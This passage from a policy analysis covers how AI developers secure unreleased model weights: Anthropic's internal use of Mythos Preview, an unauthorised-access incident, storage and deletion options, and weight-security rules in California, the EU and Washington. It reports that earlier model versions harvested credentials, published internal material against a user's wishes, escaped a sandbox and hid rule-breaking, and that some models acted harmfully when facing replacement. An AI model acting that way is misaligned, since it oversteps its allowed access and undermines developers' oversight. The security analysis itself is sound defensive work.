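Anthropic says it began the April effort because its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and the company was using far more autonomous agents than its access controls were designed for. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Among other changes, it cut the number of human and automated accounts with permanent access to systems containing weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

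These measures would have been just as useful in February, when staff started using Mythos Preview. They were probably not fully in place then, since Anthropic lists them as results of work that mostly began in April. The weights were in internal use for six weeks before the announcement, and most teams finished their security work only about four months after that use began. Withholding the model from the public did not shorten this period.

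### Attackers outside the standard

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on April 7, adds some detail on the ASL-3 controls that protected the weights at that time. Administrators had to log in again every hour, which limited the use of a stolen session. The systems rejected sensitive requests from unapproved network locations, even with valid credentials.

The ASL-3 standard does not cover defense against the most capable states or "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as any insiders who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. An engineer with such access would count even without special hacking skill. Anthropic said that defending against these groups would take more investment in security than it had made so far.

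The excluded attackers are those most likely to want Mythos Preview or be able to copy it. A state could use the model to break into other countries' systems, and an employee who can request access to the files has fewer barriers to get past than an outsider. The security effort that began in April probably made theft harder for both groups, but Anthropic hasn't said that its defences would now stop them.

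AI agents are another kind of insider. Anthropic reports a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. Some of these versions obtained credentials for messaging services, code storage and Anthropic's API by searching computer memory. One posted internal technical material on a public website against the user's wishes.

Another version escaped from a sandbox after a simulated user told it to try. Anthropic says the model didn't show that it could reach its own weights, which were on a separate system with stronger security. Still, an agent that collects credentials or publishes internal code can unintentionally help a human thief. Anthropic acknowledges that it sometimes gave Mythos Preview relatively sensitive access, which increased the risk of exposing data.

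### Unauthorised use in April

The unauthorised group that used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview in April met in a private Discord channel. Its members guessed the model's web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that they based the guess on details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training data supplier.

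Nothing in these reports suggests that the group obtained the weights, and Anthropic said it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. The company could therefore still cut off the group's access.

The incident still shows two weaknesses that a thief could exploit. First, information from one breach helped people get past a barrier at another company, and knowing how a developer names its systems could also help someone find its weight files. Second, the group reportedly still had access about two weeks later. Anthropic had limited the model to a few approved organisations, but it either didn't notice the extra users or failed to remove them.

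### What withholding the model achieved

Keeping Mythos Preview from the public prevented a great deal of misuse. Ordinary criminals couldn't open an account and ask for attacks on unpatched software, and partners that maintain important software had time to find and fix flaws. Rivals also had far fewer chances to distil the model from its answers. Serving fewer customers probably required fewer servers, although Anthropic's own staff and agents used the model heavily.

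The final version of Claude Mythos Preview was not the only one worth stealing. Anthropic saved snapshots throughout training and made a "helpful only" version without safeguards. In biology tests with outside experts, it used a helpful-only version from an earlier snapshot, and it judged that version's dangerous abilities comparable to those of the model it gave partners. A thief who stole the earlier version would therefore have gained most of the final model's dangerous abilities.

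Anthropic also gave up secrecy when it announced the model and described its hacking abilities. It had good reasons, since software companies needed to know that many more flaws would soon come to light. But every intelligence agency also learned from the announcement that the weights existed and were unusually valuable. Publicising a withheld model may increase the number of serious theft attempts about as much as releasing it would.

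The withholding period was short. On May 28, Anthropic said that it had made "swift progress" on safeguards and would offer models with comparable hacking abilities to all customers within weeks, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). It then released a new model in two versions. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as the version for general use, with extra safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, and only trusted partners can use it.

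This arrangement limits use of the model much more than it limits copying of the weights. Anthropic says its generally released models include classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers. If these classifiers are the main difference between the two versions, every server that runs Fable 5 for the public holds weights about as dangerous as those of Mythos 5. A company could therefore truthfully say that it restricts its most dangerous model to partners, even though the underlying weights are as widely distributed as those of any public product.

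### Keeping the strongest models inside

Mills (2026) reported for Axios on November 24, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to stop releasing their strongest models. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions, who said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff wanted to reserve future models for internal use, while others thought the companies should stop training new ones.

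OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training and includes how it uses its own models.

The staff's main concern was control, but the spokesperson's point applies equally to theft. A developer can keep an internal-only model in fewer data centres, unless it needs many servers for its own research agents. But the model may become more valuable to a thief, because rivals can't buy access to anything similar.

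Such a model also would not stay secret for long if the company published the model's work. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Everyone who read about the proof learned that Anthropic had a model worth stealing. Some people at the companies suggest sharing the benefits of internal models through specialised products in fields such as science and mathematics. A product that returns only finished results would give distillers less to copy than an ordinary chat service would, but it would do little to stop a thief inside the company's network.

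Internal-only models are already common. Anthropic told Axios in August that it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory models that it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. These models never go through a pre-release check, so a check before internal use may be the only formal one they get.

### A gate before wide internal use

Such a gate could begin with capability tests on a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and the tests would account for any further training a thief might do. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview was a partial gate of this kind. It covered some abilities, such as evading monitors, but concentrated on misbehaviour. Anthropic plans to repeat the review for future models. OpenAI imposed a different kind of gate in August, when it paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet the company's new security requirements.

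A day of testing will miss rare problems. If a model does something harmful with probability p in each interaction, the chance that testers see no examples in N interactions is (1 − p)ᴺ. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, they need about

N = 3/p

Anthropic says early versions of Mythos Preview broke rules and tried to hide it in less than 0.001 percent of interactions. Even at exactly that rate, testers would need about 300,000 interactions to be confident of seeing a case, and they would also have to recognise it. Anthropic later found that the review had missed the most worrying behaviour, which emerged only when more staff used the model on long tasks.

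A company can deal with this by widening access in stages. A small group might use the model for a week under close monitoring, then a few teams, then everyone. The company should also assume that some dangerous behaviour will get through, and make sure a misbehaving agent cannot reach the weights.

A second requirement could be a security standard that names the attackers it is meant to stop. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does this, but OpenAI's framework doesn't. However, Anthropic's scaling policy doesn't make stronger security a condition of internal use. It requires Anthropic to explain afterward, in a risk report, how it decided to deploy certain high-risk models internally between reports.

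Finally, the gate could limit how many people and agents can reach the weights. Both companies have reduced permanent access rights this year. Anthropic also didn't let Mythos Preview manage access controls, so the model couldn't simply grant itself more permissions. Anthropic is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. RAND's benchmarks recommend a maximum number of people or accounts with access to the weights, but neither company has published one.

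Even a strict check before internal use comes after pre-training. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed pre-training for a recent model to allow for more security. That resembles the promise Anthropic made in 2023 and later dropped. The delay shows that such a rule is workable, but because it was voluntary, outsiders can't rely on the company to do the same next time.

### Three ways for exposure to end

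Taking a model out of use doesn't delete its weights, so they can still be stolen. When the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models in June 2026, the company could restore them within three weeks because it still had the weights.

| Option | What a thief would need | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Delete every copy | A copy taken earlier or one the developer missed | The model itself |
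| Store the weights offline | Physical access to the storage and the decryption key | Quick access to the model |
| Publish the weights | Nothing, since anyone can download them | Control over who uses the model |

Publishing the weights of a model like Mythos Preview would give every criminal the abilities that led Anthropic to withhold it. Publishing makes more sense for an old model whose abilities anyone can already get from other open-weight models. But by then a theft would do little harm, so the developer gains little security by publishing.

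Offline storage reduces the risk of theft but does not eliminate it. The developer can store encrypted copies of the model on disconnected drives in guarded buildings, keeping at least two in case a drive fails. A thief then has to get into a building or recruit someone who works there.

The developer can also split the decryption key so that no single person can use it. In a method called secret sharing, a computer picks a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key. Five custodians each receive a different point elsewhere on the curve. Any three of them can combine their points to work out the parabola and recover the key, but two can learn nothing about it, because for every possible key there is a parabola that passes through their points.

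If each custodian independently has a 2 percent chance per year of giving up a point to a thief, the chance that a thief gets at least three in a given year is about 1 in 13,000. The company can still recover the key if two custodians accidentally lose their points. The scheme works only if nobody keeps a complete copy of the key elsewhere.

### The promise to keep the weights

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve its models, which rules out deleting most of the important ones. Its reasons included the value of old models to researchers and users, the models' possible interests, and a concern about their behaviour. In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. Anthropic hopes such behaviour will be less likely if retirement is reversible.

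The promise extends to models in significant internal use, which appears to include Mythos Preview and Model 2. If so, Anthropic has to guard the weights of some models indefinitely because it once used them internally, even if it considers them too dangerous to release or never planned to release them. The number of models it has to guard grows with each generation.

Small risks add up over such long periods. At the invented storage rate used earlier, 0.1 percent a month, the chance that someone steals a particular model within ten years is about 11 percent. If offline storage cuts the rate to 0.01 percent, the chance falls to 1.2 percent. The promise is much safer if the company moves retired models offline, but it has to take a model out of that storage to bring it back for users or researchers.

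Anthropic could still delete the helpful-only versions, intermediate checkpoints, and any extra copies on cloud servers, which would leave fewer places to guard. It might also want an exception, like the deletion provision its scaling policy once had, for a model whose weights it can no longer protect.

### Confirming that every copy is gone

A developer can't readily confirm that it has deleted every copy of a model. If cloud companies have hosted the model, the developer has to rely on their word that they have deleted any copies on their machines. Solid-state drives can also keep a deleted file's data in areas that ordinary software can't see.

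Automated searches can miss copies of a model's weights. A computer can calculate a short fingerprint for each weight file and look for matches, but changing a single number in the file changes the fingerprint. A search for exact matches would therefore miss a compressed copy, a fine-tuned version or a file that someone had split into parts. Destroying the encryption keys avoids many of these problems, but it doesn't help with unencrypted copies.

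A developer can estimate how many copies it has missed by having two teams search independently. Suppose the first team finds a copies, the second finds b, and c of them are the same. The second team found a fraction c/a of the first team's copies, so it probably found about the same fraction of all copies. The estimated total is then

b ÷ (c/a) = ab/c

If the first team finds 40 copies, the second finds 36, and 30 of those are found by both, the estimated total is 48. Together the teams have found 46, so about two are probably still missing. The true number could be higher, because a copy that is hard for one team to find is likely to be hard for the other too.

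Outsiders have even less evidence to rely on. A developer can show a regulator its deletion records, but these cover only the copies it knew about. It also can't search a thief's computers for others. To be reasonably confident that deletion has ended the danger, the developer needs reliable records of who accessed the weights, going back to the first useful checkpoint.

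## Laws on unreleased weights: California, the European Union and Washington

Companies can rewrite their own security promises, as Anthropic and OpenAI both have. A law can make such promises binding, but if it applies only from release, it does not protect a model in training. Nor does it protect the stored copies of a withdrawn model if it stops applying at withdrawal.

| Rule | What starts it | What ends it | Status in December 2026 |
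|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Starting to train a very large model | Not stated | In force since January |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | The main pre-training run, if the model reaches the EU market | Publishing the weights or securely deleting them | In force, with enforcement since August |
| US executive order of 2023 | Developing a very large model, or intending to | Not stated | Revoked in January 2025 |
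| US export rule of January 2025 | Sending unpublished weights abroad | Publishing the weights | Not enforced |
| US executive order of June 2026 | A planned release | The release | Voluntary |
| Commerce Department order of June 12, 2026 | A letter to Anthropic | A decision by the department | Lifted on June 30 |

### California: publishing a plan and keeping to it

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The Act covers a developer that has only just begun a run if it intends to use that much computing.

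A common rule of thumb for the number of operations in pre-training is

6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of California's threshold.

The main duties apply to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, its cybersecurity practices "to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. A well-funded start-up with little revenue can therefore train a model above the threshold without publishing anything about its security. If it never releases the model, it has to do little more than report serious incidents to the state.

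SB 53 sets no minimum standard for security, so a company could describe defences that would stop only amateurs and still meet the requirement. But the company must then do what it has described, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company can later weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

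The Act doesn't define "unreleased". The term is more sensibly read as applying to the weights, since a company can release a model without releasing its weights, as OpenAI has done with GPT-6 Astra. The duty then lasts until the company publishes or deletes the weights. If "unreleased" instead meant that customers can't yet use the model, the duty would end at the product launch, just when the number of copies increases.

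There is some doubt about the start as well. A developer is covered once it begins training, but the framework has to apply to its "frontier models", and the Act defines these as models that someone has already trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a company uses 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations per second. It reaches the threshold after

10²⁶ ÷ (10⁵ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds

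or about 29 days. Read literally, the Act doesn't require the framework to cover the new model's checkpoints until then. Most large developers already have other models above the threshold and are unlikely to write weaker rules for the first month of a run, so the gap matters mainly for a company training its first.

### Internal use and reportable thefts

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Under the Act, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and the model plays one of a few listed roles, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon.

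The definition covers risks from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". A company's framework therefore has to address dangerous models that nobody is using, even though Anthropic's risk reports can leave them out. But the quarterly summaries cover only internal use, so they needn't mention a model in storage. They are also exempt from public records requests. The public wouldn't have learned of Model 2 from these summaries if Anthropic hadn't chosen to disclose it.

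The duty to report thefts is narrow. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which includes unauthorised access to a model's weights or their removal, but only if this "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence agency copies a model, the developer doesn't have to report it under this provision until someone gets hurt, which is too late for a warning. A shorter deadline of 24 hours applies when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only if it already counts as a critical safety incident.

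None of the four leaks described earlier is known to have hurt anyone, so a law like this wouldn't have brought them to light. A developer may have to report sooner if its own model steals the weights. The Act also counts incidents, even without an injury, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

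The Act also protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general that their employer has broken the law, including by failing to follow its published framework. A security engineer who knows that the company hasn't encrypted its checkpoints as promised could therefore report the failure before any theft.

Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, targets only large developers of leading models. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted this when both were still bills.

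### Europe: protection from the first day of pre-training

The EU's AI Act requires developers to provide adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. A model like Llama 3 405B would be well above that threshold. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

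Signatories promise to protect their models throughout the "entire model lifecycle". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that this lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run". Small experimental runs beforehand don't count. Everything the developer later makes from that run belongs to the same model, so the duty extends to checkpoints, compressed copies and post-training candidates, including the weakly protected test copies that a thief would look for.

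Signatories must keep protecting the weights until they are "made publicly available for download or securely deleted", so withdrawing a model from customers does not end the duty.

The Code's one exemption from the security commitment is for a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This is reasonable, since a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one that is free. It also means the duty can end without the developer doing anything. If open-weight models trail a company's best model by nine months, for example, the company may be able to drop the protection about nine months after finishing that model.

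The same exemption could delay the start, because an early checkpoint is worse than many open-weight models. A developer that relied on this would have to keep comparing its checkpoints with open-weight models during training and strengthen its security in time. The comparison is also hard when a model is worse at most things but better at one. A specialised biology model might score below an open-weight model on nearly every test and still be the one terrorists would want. The Code doesn't say that a model must be inferior in every dangerous capability to be exempt, but that is the safest reading.

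### Attackers, measures and the market condition

Each signatory must define a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop, which must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". The Code doesn't mention states by name, but a developer of a model with strong hacking abilities could hardly deny expecting them to attack. The Code does mention insiders, some of whom are outside the scope of Anthropic's ASL-3 standard.

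The Code then lists measures for unreleased weights. Signatories keep a register of every device and location where weights are stored, encrypt stored copies, decrypt them only into temporary memory, and limit how fast data can leave through interfaces. A training system like ByteDance's saves pieces of each checkpoint on the training machines' own disks, so the register would have to include thousands of machines.

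This is far more specific than anything in SB 53, but it leaves many decisions to developers. The Code calls for limits on the flow of data but sets no number, and a limit of 10 megabits per second would still allow the weights of Llama 3 405B to be copied out in about a week. Developers can substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives. They can also introduce the required protections in stages as a model becomes more capable, so they have to judge when a checkpoint has become dangerous. OpenAI's experience with Astra shows that a developer can easily make this judgement too late.

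The biggest limitation is that the AI Act itself places its duties on a "provider", a company that places a model on the EU market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that trains a model and never offers it in the EU may therefore have no duty under the Act to protect it, even though the model's lifecycle, as the Commission defines it, would have begun with pre-training.

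A company that plans to sell a model in Europe should secure it from the first day, because the duty covers the model's whole lifecycle, while a company that decides from the outset to keep a model internal may not be covered. Selling access to a single European partner could be enough to trigger the duty, since the first supply for use in the course of business counts under the law, even if it is free.

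Another recital in the AI Act, number 97, says the duties shouldn't apply when a developer uses its own model purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others. A model that writes much of the code for a company's products might not qualify for this exception. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. California's law is clearer about whether it covers internal-only models, but it says much less about protecting them.

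### What the Commission learns, and when

A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the 10²⁵ threshold. Companies allocate chips long before a run, so under the guidelines they should estimate the total compute before pre-training starts. The Commission can therefore learn of a model before its first checkpoint exists.

Signatories must then finalise a general safety and security framework within four weeks of that notice, and give the Commission's AI Office a copy within five business days. A developer that uses all the time allowed will deliver the framework about seven weeks after it knew that the model would pass the threshold, when a long pre-training run may still be under way.

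The company describes how it protects the particular model much later, in a "Model Report". The AI Office receives this report by the time the model reaches the market, or up to 15 business days afterwards if the office agrees and gets an interim report. OpenAI had GPT-4's base model for about seven months before release. Under the Code's timetable, a regulator might have seen a general plan early in that period and the specific security measures only at the end.

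The Code is stricter about theft than California's law. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, including the removal of its weights, within five days, even if no one has been injured.

### OpenAI's answer to both laws

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28 to explain how its practices fit the two sets of rules. The document serves as OpenAI's framework under California's law and as a public summary of the framework the EU Code requires. An Irish subsidiary is responsible for compliance in Europe.

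The framework's public wording on security is often less specific than the Code's.

| The Code's measure | OpenAI's public framework |
|---|---|
| A stated goal naming the attackers to stop | No attackers named |
| A register of every device and location that stores weights | Not mentioned |
| At least 256-bit encryption, with keys on a dedicated security chip | Encryption in storage and transit, with no stated strength |
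| Confidential computing during use, as appropriate | Not mentioned |
| Checks at least every six months on which people and software have access | "Regular review" |
| Background checks on staff who might get access to the weights | Screening and regular training |

OpenAI may nevertheless have these measures. The company calls its list non-exhaustive, and the AI Office is entitled to an unredacted version. Publishing every detail could also help a thief. But an outsider can't tell from the document whether the weights are safe from a foreign state.

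The scope of OpenAI's risk assessments is a bigger problem. OpenAI says they apply to models that outsiders can use, and to internal models only in some cases and only for the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. That wording covers a model that escapes its controls during internal use, but it doesn't obviously cover an internal model that is dangerous only if someone steals it. The security section promises to protect unreleased weights, so OpenAI presumably encrypts such a model too, but the stated scope doesn't require the company to assess how much harm a thief could do with it.

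If an assessment finds that the remaining risk is too high, the result also mainly affects release. OpenAI says it won't deploy the model without further safeguards. Under its separate Preparedness Framework, the company can halt development too, as it partly did for Astra.

### Washington's two early attempts

A former federal rule, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, required companies developing the largest models, or intending to, to report the "ownership and possession" of the weights and the physical and digital measures protecting them. For most models, the threshold was 10²⁶ operations. Companies would have had to report their plans before a training run, earlier than under any of the other rules discussed here. The order set no minimum level of security, but officials could have learned of a poorly protected model in time to act.

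It lasted less than 15 months, until President Trump revoked it within hours of returning to office in January 2025 (Loesel, 2026, *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*).

A week before that, the Commerce Department had issued an export rule that required licences to send certain unpublished weights abroad. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and stopped applying once the weights were published, since nobody can control the export of a file that is free to download. The duty began when the weights moved, whether or not customers could use the model, so the rule concerned possession. It offered little protection against theft inside the United States, because a spy would not apply for a licence.

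Companies don't have to follow the rule, but sources disagree about its legal status. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the department rescinded it in May 2025, while the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it.

### Thirty days before release

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that lets developers of the most capable models voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly rules out any licensing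 requirement for developing or distributing models.

The 30 days are counted back from a release, so government testers get access late. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it and gave it to partners. If the order had applied then, testers would have got access no earlier than 12 days after internal use began, and well after training had produced the first valuable checkpoints. The period never starts for a model with no planned release.

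The administration reportedly completed the details in early August but didn't publish them, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The details could include rules on how companies store weights. If so, the public can't check those rules.

### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

Ten days after signing that order, the administration took a much less voluntary step. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that officials had tried and failed to persuade the company to hold back the models. They had also heard that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards.

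On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before the company exported the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreign citizens on Anthropic's staff. The company couldn't immediately check every user's nationality, so it cut off access for all users.

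Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains the dispute over the safeguards in detail but doesn't mention the weights. Nothing public suggests that the government told Anthropic to delete them, move them offline or reduce the number of copies. An official told Axios that the model had to stay "locked down" until the government had strengthened its own systems, but the company restricted only access to the model.

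Anthropic certainly kept the weights, because customers could use Fable 5 again the day after the department lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) promises that access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft will return as quickly as possible, but it doesn't say whether copies stayed on those companies' machines in the meantime.

The withdrawal can have reduced the risk of theft only slightly. At the invented rates used earlier, 19 days of public use carry a 0.6 percent chance of theft, compared with 0.3 percent for internal use and 0.06 percent for storage. Even if Anthropic had stored the model securely the same evening, the order would have lowered the risk by only 0.54 percentage points. It also reduced the number of possible insider thieves, because foreign employees lost access for two weeks, but some of those employees may have been protecting the weights.

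This omission is odd given the stated reason for the order. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models. Blocking accounts stops such a service from signing up under false names, but it doesn't stop the service from stealing the weights, which few other attackers could do.

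Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that when Lutnick relaxed the rules for Mythos on June 26, his department said it had evaluated "diversion risks" and found the safeguards appropriate. The evaluation may have covered the security of the weights. The changes Anthropic has described are a new filter, which blocks the reported trick more than 99 percent of the time, and more cooperation with the government on testing and jailbreaks.

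### Access and possession in export law

The government's legal case was probably strongest for restricting access to the weights and weakest for what it actually stopped. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen in the United States as an export to that person's home country. An engineer who opens the weight files has probably received the technology, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. A customer who only asks the model questions never sees the weights, the architecture or the code.

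Mayer Brown adds that the Commerce Department stated in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely isn't an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already have that power. On June 23, one of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order. The department could reply that access makes distillation possible, but export rules don't normally treat the possibility of extraction as a transfer.

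In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) sees policy shifting more broadly from controlling objects such as weights to controlling who may use a model and for what. He finds this understandable because he thinks the most important strategic risks come from using a model rather than possessing it.

A stolen file harms nobody until someone runs it, but governments can control use only through the company that provides the model. Once a thief has the weights, the government has no provider to write to. Rules on access therefore depend on the weights being secure, and the June order assumed they were.

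### Penalties and untested enforcement

Most of these rules have barely been tested. The Commission could not enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models until August 2, 2026, a year after they began to apply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). California's emergency office doesn't have to publish its first annual summary of incidents until 2027. According to Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI*, a federal order of December 2025 is also meant to override state AI laws, and SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it.

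The EU can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, less than 1 percent of the cost of training a leading model. If a company thinks it has a one in five chance of being caught, its expected fine for a single violation is at most $200,000, which is less than the cost of one experienced security engineer. A company that breaks several promises could be fined several times, and bad publicity may deter it more than the fines do.

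### Why legislators prefer release dates

A release is easy to regulate because the company announces it and the date is clear. During training, a developer can save a checkpoint to private storage without anyone outside knowing, and even the developer may not be able to tell which checkpoint was the first dangerous one. Legislators who want a clear rule therefore have good reason to attach duties to release, as SB 53 does for the reports that accompany a new model.

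California's legislators told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to consider their "external verifiability", meaning whether someone other than the developer can tell if a model is covered. They also wanted developers to know before training whether the law would apply.

The Commission's approach shows that a law can start the duty at the beginning of a large pre-training run, without identifying the first dangerous checkpoint. The start of the run is a definite event that the company has planned for months. The company then has to protect some early checkpoints that nobody would want to steal, but this adds little burden if the secure storage has to be ready soon anyway.

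Computing power is an imperfect guide to danger. Developers can distil a large model's abilities into a smaller one, and SB 53 doesn't make clear whether the computing behind the large model counts towards the smaller one's total. A specialised biology model could also be dangerous far below either threshold. The 2023 executive order set a much lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but neither California nor the EU has copied it.

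An authority can know that a run has started without knowing whether the weights are secure. The Code's register of copies could help if regulators ask for it, since the Commission can now demand information from developers. If a company reported that pre-training would begin in March but its register lists no checkpoints before June, either the run started late or the register is missing three months of copies.
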